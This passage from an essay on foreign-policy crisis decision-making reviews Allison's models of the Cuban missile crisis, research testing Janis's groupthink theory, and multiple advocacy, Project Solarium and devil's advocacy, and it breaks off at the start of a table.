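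Later evidence contradicts some of Allison's details. He listed Rusk among the supporters of an air strike, but the minutes of 20 October show him backing the blockade. He also described Robert Kennedy as looking for a way to avoid a strike from the outset, but Robert Kennedy was still considering one that weekend. Allison's account of McNamara is more convincing, because the records also show McNamara supporting the blockade.

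### The navy's blockade and the missing palm trees

The models differ more sharply over how the navy ran the blockade. According to the standard accounts, the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Kennedy agreed and overruled the navy's protests. A rational-actor analyst can stop there, because the order served Kennedy's purpose.

Allison suspected that the navy had kept to its own plan. A boarding party from the destroyer John R. Pierce searched the freighter Marucla 180 miles north-east of Nassau, after American ships had trailed it since the previous evening. From this he calculated that the Pierce had been stationed on the navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He also thought Kennedy might have had to let one or more Soviet ships through because the line had not moved. If so, the navy had forced a bargain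 on the president it was supposed to obey.

McNamara went to the navy's command centre to ask how it would stop the first ship. Admiral George Anderson, the navy's head, waved a manual of regulations at him and shouted that the answers were in there. "I want to know what you are going to do, now," McNamara replied. The quarrel makes Allison's suspicion plausible, but he called parts of his reconstruction speculative. In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) also conceded that new evidence had disproved some of the original explanations, so the claim that the navy did not move the line is best regarded as a hypothesis.

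Moscow shipped the missiles to Cuba in secret, then built launch sites that American analysts could recognise from the air. A single planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have done this. The organisational explanation is that the crews may simply have followed their usual pattern. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find this explanation interesting, but add that there may also have been sound engineering reasons for the pattern.

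But Cuba was also a poor hiding place. Radchenko and Zubok describe in *Blundering on the brink* how Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the island in July 1962 and saw that it had too few palm trees to hide the missiles. According to HistoryNet, Mikoyan had raised the same problem when Khrushchev presented the plan on 21 May. Routine may explain the layout of the sites, but Khrushchev went ahead after hearing a correct objection from a senior colleague.

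### What the critics attacked

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that Allison had understated the president's power. He wrote that presidents appoint the main players, decide whose advice to hear and can impose their own values on the issues they care about. He also thought the bargaining model gave leaders an excuse, because voters have no one to blame if policy emerges from a struggle that nobody controls.

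The events of October 1962 support much of this. Kennedy chose who sat on ExComm, refused to retaliate for the lost U-2 and offered to remove the Jupiters despite most of his advisers' objections. But Allison had already called the president a "superpower" among lesser but considerable powers. Both men could be right if, as in the Gulf War research, presidents dominate the final choice but agencies shape the options. These limits do not excuse a president who fails to question what the agencies give him. Kennedy asked the air force again on 21 October whether a surgical strike was possible, but nobody examined the assumption behind its answer.

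Another objection is that officials' jobs are a poor guide to what they will recommend, as David Welch argued in 1992 in one of the critiques that Hoyt (2000) lists. In ExComm, for example, McNamara and Taylor disagreed although both came from the Pentagon. Dillon, the Treasury secretary, first favoured an air strike, in which his department had no obvious stake, and Bundy changed his mind overnight.

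Allison had claimed that officials' jobs predict their opinions with high reliability only on certain kinds of issue, such as budgets and weapons purchases, and had said that personality and past commitments also mattered. These qualifications protect the model from the counterexamples but make it harder to test, because no opinion can count against the model if an analyst can attribute any opinion to either the job or the person.

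Bendor and Hammond asked how many decision-makers each of the three models assumes, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. The rational-actor model clearly assumes one perfectly rational decision-maker with complete information. The other two were harder to separate because both could describe several people with conflicting goals, limited reasoning ability and incomplete information. In 1972 Allison and Morton Halperin combined these two into a single model, which Bendor and Hammond considered a mistake because neither was clear enough to merge.

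They also thought Allison had made the rational actor too simple. A real government can pursue several goals at once, care about its long-term reputation and choose without knowing what its opponent will do. Their example is a game in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none.

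If the Soviet Union installs missiles with probability p, close inspection has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and casual inspection has an expected value of −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p. These are equal when p = 0.6. If p were lower, the Americans would inspect casually, which would make it worthwhile to install missiles. If p were higher, they would inspect closely, and the Soviet Union would do better not to install them. In the only equilibrium, each side is unpredictable to the other. The payoffs are invented, but the reasoning means that a surprise does not prove irrationality or a bureaucratic blunder.

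Bendor and Hammond argue, against the organisational model, that simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Chess has only six kinds of piece, yet its possible games are practically endless. Organisations can also perform better than the people in them. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work independently on a key part of its Polaris missile. If three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

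Allison and Zelikow answered some of these criticisms in the 1999 edition. They added game theory and psychology to the rational-actor model. They renamed the second model "organisational behaviour" and gave more attention to how organisations expand what a government can do before they limit it. The third model, now called "governmental politics", drew on research on small groups, including who takes part, how they frame the issue and what rule they use to decide. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein concluded that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the original conceptual problems.

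### What each model would have a government fix

If a crisis response is mainly one leader's reasoned choice, the obvious reform is better analysis. In the missile crisis, that would have meant Kennedy's advisers examining Bohlen's proposal for secret diplomacy as thoroughly as the blockade, and asking what they would do if the blockade failed. They would also have needed time to do this, and Allison and Zelikow thought that by 1999 a president would expect news of a similar threat to leak within 48 hours.

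If organisations determine what leaders can do, most of the preparation has to happen before the crisis. Officials need to know which operations each agency has rehearsed, how long its reports take to arrive and what assumptions lie behind its estimates. Separate teams can check an important estimate, but the Polaris calculation holds only if the teams are independent. Three teams relying on the same manual would probably have made the same mistake about the missiles.

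If officials decide by bargaining, the group's membership and its access to the leader matter most. Robert Kennedy later guessed that the world might have been blown up if any of six of the fourteen people involved in the US deliberations over the Cuban missile crisis had been president. Alexander George tried to make the bargaining fairer through multiple advocacy, in which advisers with different views argue before the leader.

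ExComm's members held a mix of opinions but did not correct the air force's mistaken estimate, so changing the people in the room is no substitute for checking the information they receive. But correcting the estimate could have made the outcome worse. Allison counted the mistake among several things that stopped Kennedy from ordering an air strike, and the committee knew too little about the Soviet troops and nuclear weapons in Cuba to see how dangerous a strike would have been.

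## Does groupthink explain bad decisions, and does good process lead to good outcomes?

In April 1961, eighteen months before the missile crisis, a brigade of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA to overthrow Castro landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated it within days. Many of the advisers who let Kennedy approve the plan also advised him during the missile crisis, including Rusk, McNamara, Dillon, Bundy and Robert Kennedy. "How could we have been so stupid?" Kennedy asked. Irving Janis thought these advisers were too able for stupidity to be the explanation. In *Groupthink*, he argued that able people can reason badly together because they care too much about staying united.

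### A chain from closeness to failure

Janis first published the idea of groupthink in 1971 and added to it as he studied more cases. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes his mature theory as a causal chain that starts with several conditions. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, though cohesion alone is not enough. It may also have little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no settled procedure for examining choices, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The situation adds pressure when members face a serious threat and see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. A recent failure, a very hard task or a choice with no morally right answer can also lower their confidence.

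These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which Janis thought observers could recognise by eight symptoms. Most of his examples come from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Janis's example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed that they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Rationalising away warnings | In 1964 some officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks; when someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was another four weeks |
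| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright explained his misgivings at Kennedy's invitation, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotyped views of opponents | The advisers assumed that Castro's air force and army were too weak to stop the landing, and that he could not put down an uprising |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once |
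| Self-censorship | The White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan without realising it |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections, and Rusk did not pass on those of three other officials |

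The next step in the chain is a set of seven defects in the decision-making itself. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives. It does not re-examine its preferred option when new risks appear, or return to the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours facts that support its choice and makes no plans for setbacks. Janis believed that these defects lower the chance of success.

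The Bay of Pigs fits the later part of this chain well but the beginning less well. The advisers were wrong about Castro's air force, his army and his ability to control the population, and Janis found that none of them had questioned the CIA planners about these assumptions. But Kennedy had been president for less than three months when the exiles landed, so his advisers had had little time to become a close-knit group.

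The case also raises doubts about how groupthink works. Janis thought members suppressed their doubts without meaning to, because they had absorbed the group's norms. But Schlesinger knew he disagreed and later reproached himself for keeping quiet. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, McCauley separated the two processes in 1989. He found that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions some members went along in public without being persuaded, while in four other groupthink cases they came to believe in the group's choice. A leader can draw out doubts like Schlesinger's by calling on the person, which Kennedy failed to do with Schlesinger when he polled the advisers at the most important meeting, but that would not work with someone who has talked himself out of his doubts.

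Even a member who speaks up may have little effect. President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam tolerated dissenters who kept their criticism inside the group and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers could keep objecting, but everyone knew what he would say and could discount it.

### Was the missile crisis really the opposite?

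Janis contrasted the failures he studied with two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War. The missile crisis is a useful comparison with the Bay of Pigs because many of the advisers were the same. They had worked together for longer by October 1962, so a lack of cohesion is unlikely to explain why they did better. Kennedy's conduct is a more likely explanation. In 1961 he had let the CIA dominate his meetings, but on 19 October 1962 his advisers argued without him and criticised each other's plans.

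McCauley suggested that ExComm made two decisions, the first badly and the second well. It quickly agreed that the missiles required a tough military response, then carefully considered which response to choose. This account is consistent with the committee's neglect of secret diplomacy, but it fits Janis's theory poorly. McCauley counted six of Janis's eight antecedent conditions in the first decision and five in the second, so the conditions were nearly the same even though the second discussion was better.

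The historian Lubna Qureshi (2026) went further in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, presented at the American Historical Association's January meeting. Qureshi argues that false premises guided ExComm throughout, mainly the assumption that Khrushchev was aiming at Berlin, which Bernstein and Morgan also criticise. Qureshi adds that the White House punished Adlai Stevenson for dissent by smearing him as an appeaser.

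People can reach the same wrong conclusion separately from the same poor information, so a shared mistake is not necessarily groupthink. Evidence of groupthink would be a member who doubted the Berlin theory but kept quiet, or who voiced the doubt and was pressured to stop. The treatment of Stevenson is closer to what Janis described, but Stevenson did speak, and Kennedy secretly adopted part of his proposal by promising to remove the missiles in Turkey. Gibson's finding that members avoided talking about the blockade failing is stronger evidence against Janis's favourable view.

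### Do the symptoms occur together?

Philip Tetlock ran one of the first systematic tests of groupthink in 1979. He coded public statements by leading decision-makers in three of Janis's groupthink cases (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and in the two cases Janis considered successes. The speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies, as Janis would have expected. They did not speak more harshly of their communist opponents, but Tetlock thought public statements might be too insensitive a measure to detect this difference. Relying on public statements also weakens the results that supported Janis, because a government defending a war has reason to simplify in public, whatever its members say in private.

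In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues studied ten cases using Q-sort, a method in which coders sort a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The coders described each case as historians had portrayed it in particular works. The researchers then compared these descriptions with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making. All seven of Janis's original classifications held up, and the British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler also fitted the groupthink pattern. Two cases in which Janis had suspected groupthink did not fit the pattern. These were President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran.

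This is the most thorough archival test that Esser reviews, but it could confirm Janis's reading only because its sources were written in hindsight. Historians who know that a policy failed may describe the group behind it as closed-minded, and coders who work from their books will then find a closed-minded group. Researchers have also disagreed about the Iran rescue decision. In 1984, the political scientist Steve Smith found all eight symptoms in it. Esser trusts Tetlock's result more because Smith's analysis was more casual, but the disagreement shows how easily someone looking for the symptoms can find them.

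A study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart after launch, has a similar weakness. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official investigation and found that twice as many indicated groupthink as counted against it. Indications of groupthink also became relatively more common during the last day before launch. But they had no successful launch for comparison, and they acknowledged that any theory of poor decision-making might fit the defects they found. Aldag and Fuller add that growing agreement near a deadline may simply mean that a group is making up its mind.

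### Cohesion has little support

Janis considered cohesion, the closeness of a group's members, the central cause of groupthink, but almost every test has given this claim little support. McCauley found high cohesion and an external threat in all eight decisions he examined, good and bad, so neither could explain the difference between them. The other six conditions were present 21 out of a possible 36 times in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 in the others. Excluding Watergate, in which all six were present, lowers the first figure to 15 out of 30 and halves the gap. Tetlock's 1992 study also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain and found that cohesion and stressful situations were only weakly linked to the drive for agreement.

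Watergate shows how hard cohesion is to measure. In 1974 the psychologist Bertram Raven found that the men around President Nixon did not much like each other, although each badly wanted to belong to the group. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people, when the real decision-makers were a core of five who had got on well at the time. Janis may have been right about the core, but if researchers can choose a group's boundary after seeing who liked whom, they can make almost any group look cohesive.

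Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides in advance which groups will be close. In 1977 Flowers gave four-person groups of students a case about a school with money troubles, ageing teachers and a possible strike. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, but this made no difference to how many facts or solutions they discussed. In 1985 Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which of five employees a company should lay off. The students who knew each other shared more information than the strangers did. When Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994, they found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find signs that cohesion might do harm in larger groups whose members are close because they like each other rather than because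 they care about the task.

In a 1978 groupthink experiment, Courtright asked students how the University of Iowa should recruit applicants. Groups that believed they were compatible, and were told to cooperate and work quickly, voiced the least disagreement, but their solutions were no worse than those of other groups. In 1992 Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues reviewed six such experiments in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. None had shown that groupthink conditions made decisions worse.

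In their own experiments, Turner and her colleagues gave some groups a shared label to make them feel close, and warned some that a video of a poor performance would be used in training classes. Groups that were both close and threatened made poor decisions, as Janis would predict, but so did groups that were neither. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had a distraction to blame for any failure. The researchers concluded that members of such groups are trying to protect the group's image.

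Experiments on accountability give leaders a reason not to shield a crisis group from blame, although that result might suggest they should. In 1991 Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would have to account for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, and made better and less risky decisions. A follow-up study found similar changes in how influence was shared among men but not women. Having to explain a decision may therefore affect a group differently from fearing public embarrassment, although politicians who face an inquiry usually expect both.

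### Leaders and procedures have more

The evidence on leadership is more consistent. In Flowers's experiment, groups whose leaders had been trained to press for their own choice and for unanimity proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts. Leana also found that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions. When the leader announced a solution early, these groups tended to accept it, even though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. Esser found relatively consistent support for this part of Janis's theory across the laboratory studies. In Moorhead and Montanari's 1986 study of student teams in a business simulation, however, groups whose leaders promoted a favourite option discussed more alternatives.

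Findings from real crises are consistent with most of the laboratory evidence. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) studied 19 Cold War crises and identified five sources of faulty decision-making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. Faulty decisions did not correlate with the similarity of the members or with a recent failure. Inviting people from different backgrounds may therefore not be enough to prevent groupthink.

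Only the first two of these five are conditions a government could correct before a crisis. The other three closely resemble Janis's symptoms. Finding that closed-minded groups process information badly is less informative, because ignoring information is part of being closed-minded. Aldag and Fuller make a similar objection to the research on leadership. A leader who discourages open discussion will almost by definition hear fewer alternatives, so the experiments may have confirmed something close to a truism.

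Procedures can matter even when many of the other conditions for groupthink are present. In 1992 Neck and Moorhead found five antecedent conditions but no symptoms of groupthink in the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working. The decision rule may matter too. Kameda and Sugimori found in 1993 that groups required to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. The DeLorean jury had to be unanimous, so its case suggests that careful procedures can sometimes make up for this disadvantage.

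More broadly, Aldag and Fuller argued that no study had tested the whole chain or produced results entirely consistent with it. The experiments used students working on invented problems, never politicians, military planners or managers. The case studies concentrated on disasters, which makes it impossible to tell what distinguishes a disaster from a success. Janis included two successes, but two are too few to separate the effects of half a dozen conditions.

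They also distinguished a strong version of the theory, in which the whole chain occurs in order, from a weak one, in which a few symptoms are enough. The evidence doesn't support the strong version. The weak version is hard to disprove, because good groups also seek agreement and believe in their decisions. Janis himself rejected the weak version, writing in 1989 that an analyst should find practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that cause them and the defects that follow. By that standard, not every bad committee decision is groupthink. The narrower claim that a domineering leader and careless procedures limit what a group considers has much better support.

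### Do careful groups get better results?

Janis's last link can be tested separately, because a group may search badly for options whether or not its members want to agree. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973, counting how many of the seven defects each case showed. Outside experts rated how each outcome had affected American vital interests and international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to damage American interests more and were more likely to increase conflict.

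In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, David Welch (1989) objected that the scores were only as reliable as the histories behind them. He checked the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and found that its coding relied on sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete. He also questioned the criteria for judging a good process. One bad score would not overturn a pattern across 19 cases, but if the researchers could not score this case reliably, readers have little reason to trust the scores for crises with thinner records.

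*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) repeated the exercise with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Better group structure and better handling of information were again associated with better results for national interests and international conflict. Stress and lack of time made very little difference to the outcome or to how well the group handled information. This is surprising if stress harms judgement as George described. One possible reason is that researchers usually study decisions important enough to leave a large record, so there may have been few relaxed ones for comparison.

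Their 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations. According to Fulton's review, *Group Thinking* (2010), they considered 37 variables: 11 about the situation, 11 about the group's structure, 8 about its process and 7 about the leader's psychology. Only one situational variable was statistically significant, while several measures of structure and process were. Among the leaders' traits, distrust of others was consistently associated with worse decision-making.

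Schafer and Crichlow no longer accepted Janis's advice to reduce cohesion. They recommended balancing cohesion with contrary opinions, and their account of the decision to invade Iraq in 2003 suggests why. They described the group that made it as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". Its members fought each other, but this did not stop them from shutting out unwelcome advice or planning poorly.

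They also concluded that politically skilled, self-confident leaders with a high need for power are more likely to succeed. In a 1982 experiment by Fodor and Smith, however, groups whose leaders had a high need for power shared fewer facts and considered fewer options. Both results could be true, because a president, unlike a student solving a business case, has to make large agencies carry out a decision. But the book's psychological findings cover only nine leaders, too few to settle the matter.

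### Why the link is less certain than it looks

Knowing the outcome can distort judgements of the process. Aldag and Fuller cite a 1986 experiment by Guzzo and colleagues in which people who learned that a group had performed badly inferred that its process had been poor. Having separate experts rate the outcomes, as these studies did, only partly solves the problem, because whoever scores the process still relies on memoirs and histories written by people who knew what had happened. A better test would have coders score minutes written before the outcome was known, with names and dates removed, though few crises leave records full enough for this.

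The samples are also small for the number of possible causes. If a researcher tests 30 variables that have no effect against two outcomes, about 3 of the 60 tests will look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The finding that process matters is more reliable than findings about any single variable, because it recurs across studies. But the studies use many of the same methods, and the first two groups of researchers drew on the same 19 crises.

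A more basic difficulty is that an easy crisis may produce both a careful discussion and a good result. Suppose that ten easy crises each have an 80 per cent chance of success and ten hard ones each have a 30 per cent chance, regardless of how well the group discusses them. Suppose also that groups work carefully in eight of the easy crises and two of the hard ones. The careful groups can expect 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 7 successes in ten cases, and the careless groups 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3 = 4. A researcher who ignored how hard the crises were would conclude that careful discussion had raised the success rate from 40 to 70 per cent.

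Schafer and Crichlow's weak results for threat, stress and time count somewhat against this explanation. But none of those variables measures whether a good option existed, which may matter most. Outcomes also depend on the opponent's choices. Fulton notes that the 2010 study measured success from one side without examining how the other side decided, a limitation Schafer and Crichlow acknowledged. Kennedy's blockade would have received a much lower score if Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles, even if every ExComm meeting had gone the same way.

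Flowers and Leana held difficulty constant by giving all their groups the same task, and they assigned the leaders themselves. Their results are good evidence that a leader who holds back will hear more options, at least from students, but they can't show that a president who hears more options will choose a better one. The hostage rescue in Iran is a reason not to assume this. Tetlock's team found that the decision did not fit the groupthink pattern, and Esser lists it as vigilant, yet the mission failed in the desert and eight American servicemen died.

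## Do devil's advocates and organised disagreement help?

A leader who holds back their own opinion will hear more options only if someone in the room has a different one to offer. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that presidents deliberately organise the existing disagreements between departments into a balanced debate, listen to it, and then decide. He called this system multiple advocacy.

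### What multiple advocacy requires

The president has to make sure that every serious option has an advocate, if necessary by bringing in someone from outside the government. The advocates also need roughly equal resources. George counted staff, information, access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. An official with a good case may lose because his rival sees the president every day. Inviting one person from each department is not enough, because each also needs the rank, knowledge and persuasive skill to compete with the others.

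George wanted the national security adviser to run the debate, a role he called the custodian. He thought the custodian should not also advise on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions, because these roles conflict with running a fair debate. Bundy had this conflict in October 1962, when he ran ExComm while arguing for an air strike.

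George identified nine ways the process can break down. For example, advisers may all accept one definition of the problem, as Truman's did over Korea, and so have only one course of action to discuss. Officials may also surround the option they want with "straw men" that no one would choose.

A debate can be lively but badly informed. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers argued over whether to intervene in Indochina, where communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. George thought they argued unusually vigorously but found that no participant had adequate analysis to support his case. The army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, opposed intervention and was preparing a detailed study, but he seems to have submitted it only after Eisenhower had decided to stay out.

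### Eisenhower's Solarium exercise

A year earlier, Eisenhower had organised a much more thorough debate about how to deal with the Soviet Union. It began with a conversation in the White House solarium on 8 May 1953. Three task forces then each developed a different strategy (Hudson 2023, *Solarium at 70*).

| Team | Leader | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A | George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated containment | Continue containing Soviet power, with improvements |
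| B | Major General James McCormack | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Moscow crossed it |
| C | Vice Admiral Richard Conolly | Roll back Soviet gains, including by military and covert action |

The teams worked for about six weeks in the basement of the National War College in Washington. The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) gave each team military planners, economists and experts on the Soviet Union, along with common briefings from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the State Department. It also called for the teams to meet often to compare their work, and for a panel to criticise their draft presentations. These arrangements met George's requirement for equal resources nearly twenty years before he published it.

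Eisenhower set aside 16 July for the three teams to present their results. His national security adviser, Robert Cutler, recorded in *Memorandum for the Record* that the president wanted an 8.30 start, two hours for each team, and no questions until all three had finished. According to Cutler's account in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said he had never attended a better or more persuasive presentation of staff work. He thought the teams' similarities mattered more than their differences and asked them to combine the best features of their plans.

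The teams replied that they could not agree, because they held different views of what Soviet leaders wanted and any common plan would be a watered-down compromise. When Cutler reported this, the president seemed "very put out". But the refusal was useful because it showed that the choice depended partly on an estimate of Soviet intentions, about which the teams still disagreed after six weeks of argument.

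Cutler then had the National Security Council's staff summarise the three cases for further work. In October, Eisenhower's administration adopted a policy that kept containment but relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than conventional forces. It did not simply adopt Kennan's plan. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) records that Kennan's team expected its programme to cost about $40 billion a year or more, exceeding the planned budget, and believed the economy could bear this for at least a decade.

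Solarium became famous much later. Its papers stayed secret for more than thirty years, and Hudson finds that no administration, including Eisenhower's own, adopted it as a standard procedure. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Project Solarium* (2025) recommends it as a model for governments that need to make difficult trade-offs openly and accountably. The original exercise is weak evidence that the model supports openness, because the organisers hid it behind a fictitious review of military education, and Conolly said he would have to remove 90 per cent of his presentation before Congress could see it.

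Eisenhower also limited the debate. He defined the options himself and even recommended people for the teams, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Advise the President* (2025). Organised disagreement of this kind tests the options a leader has thought of, but it won't necessarily produce one he has missed.

### Who manages the manager?

George regarded Cutler as an example of a national security adviser with a well-defined, limited role. Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that Cutler had far less influence than George's custodian would need. He thought George had described the job carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the power to do it. This is a serious problem in a crisis, when the custodian may have to tell a defence secretary to share information with a rival or to wait while someone junior speaks.

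Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen's observation that a president who chooses between conflicting advice is choosing between advisers too. Even when advisers get equal speaking time, the president will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member who has staked his prestige on a proposal, and will give more weight to the person who must carry it out.

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Alexander Moens tested George's system on four foreign policy issues from President Carter's first two years, including relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the basic principles sound but concluded that the system does not produce a range of options when the advisers already agree. He thought the custodian should join the debate in that situation. But a custodian who starts arguing for a position may keep doing so. Moens later described how Carter's national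 security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, changed from a broker into an advocate, and blamed the system's decline on the custodian's disregard for open participation and the free flow of information.

Presidents have organised their advisers in other ways. Richard Tanner Johnson called Eisenhower's and Nixon's systems formalistic, Franklin Roosevelt's competitive and Kennedy's collegial (summarised in Pfiffner, 2005, *Presidential Decision Making*). In a formalistic system, information passes up a hierarchy and the president discusses prepared papers. Roosevelt gave subordinates overlapping responsibilities so that their rivalry would produce ideas. Kennedy worked through problems with his advisers as a group.

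Formal hierarchy is slow, and officials can filter out bad news on its way up, but it can make the president consider a neglected question. George cites Destler's finding that Nixon's formal studies contributed to his decision to renounce biological weapons. Only part of the army really wanted the weapons, but neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state had been willing to bear the political consequences of recommending a change. Open competition gives the president more sources, but he has to settle the quarrels it creates, and he has little time for that in an emergency.

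Thirty years after George's proposal, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that presidents had applied the system so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. Too much disagreement can also damage a group. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* calls this "polythink", a fragmented process in which members have little commitment to each other.

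### Four ways to disagree

Leaders who cannot organise a full debate can use smaller-scale methods. People often call all of these "playing devil's advocate", but they differ in who objects and what that person has to produce.

| Device | Who objects | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A member whom the leader assigns to oppose the favoured plan | Criticism, with no need for an alternative |
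| Dialectical inquiry | Half the group | A second plan, built from the same data on opposite assumptions |
| Authentic dissent | A member who really disagrees | Whatever he or she believes |
| Red team | A separate group, preferably with no part in making the plan | An attack on the plan or on the evidence for it |

Solarium was close to dialectical inquiry, with three sides instead of two. The method brings out assumptions that a critic might not question, but it takes more work than simple criticism.

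David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared these approaches in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, using groups of business students who analysed a company's problems. Some groups split in two and developed opposing plans (dialectical inquiry), some had one half criticise the other half's plan (devil's advocacy), and the rest sought consensus. Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to keep working together, which matters for a cabinet that may have to meet again the next morning.

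Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory research in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's unchallenged plan, while dialectical inquiry showed no clear advantage over either. This is compatible with the 1986 result, which used groups seeking consensus as the comparison rather than individuals reading an expert's advice. Together, the findings suggest that a group gains from having someone attack its plan, but the benefits of also writing a rival plan are less certain.

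The critics in these experiments were playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) tested whether that matters by comparing a sincere minority with three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned view. The sincere minority stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. Assigning the role apparently made the objection less effective even when the advocate believed it.

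One possible reason is that people know a devil's advocate disagrees because the leader told him to, so they find his objections easier to dismiss than a sincere dissenter's. But the experiment measured the ideas people produced, so it doesn't show whether a government would choose better, or how a leader could get sincere dissent from people who agree.

### George Ball and the war in Vietnam

George Ball, who had sat on ExComm, was still under secretary of state when President Johnson expanded the war in Vietnam. He opposed the expansion in long memoranda and in meetings, and Johnson listened to him. On 21 July 1965 Ball told Johnson and his senior advisers that the United States could not win and should get out and accept the consequences. The others disagreed. A week later Johnson announced that he would raise the number of American troops from 75,000 to 125,000, and by 1968 there were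 more than 500,000.

Ball meant his objections, although many accounts call him a devil's advocate. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard of the objections would not think the president's advisers were divided. The label also protected Ball's position. Vice President Hubert Humphrey had no such protection when he opposed the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965. According to an account that George cites, the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months, until he decided to "get back on the team".

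James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, argued in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that the government "domesticated" its dissenters. In his account, the devil's advocate label let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel that they had considered the other side. Ball was in much the same position as the advocate in Nemeth's experiment who was assigned a view he already held.

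Johnson feared the political consequences of losing South Vietnam, and he may have understood Ball's objections and still rejected them. But Pfiffner quotes a memorandum by John McCone, the CIA director, reporting that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". In that atmosphere, letting one man object did little to help others who had doubts. A better test of a licensed dissenter is whether his objections change anything, and Ball's did not stop the escalation.

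### When no one knows enough to disagree

Some errors go uncorrected because no one in the group has a reason to object. Suppose three ministers must choose between a port and an airport for a relief operation, and every fact counts equally.

| Minister | Advantages of the port | Advantages of the airport | Apparent best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
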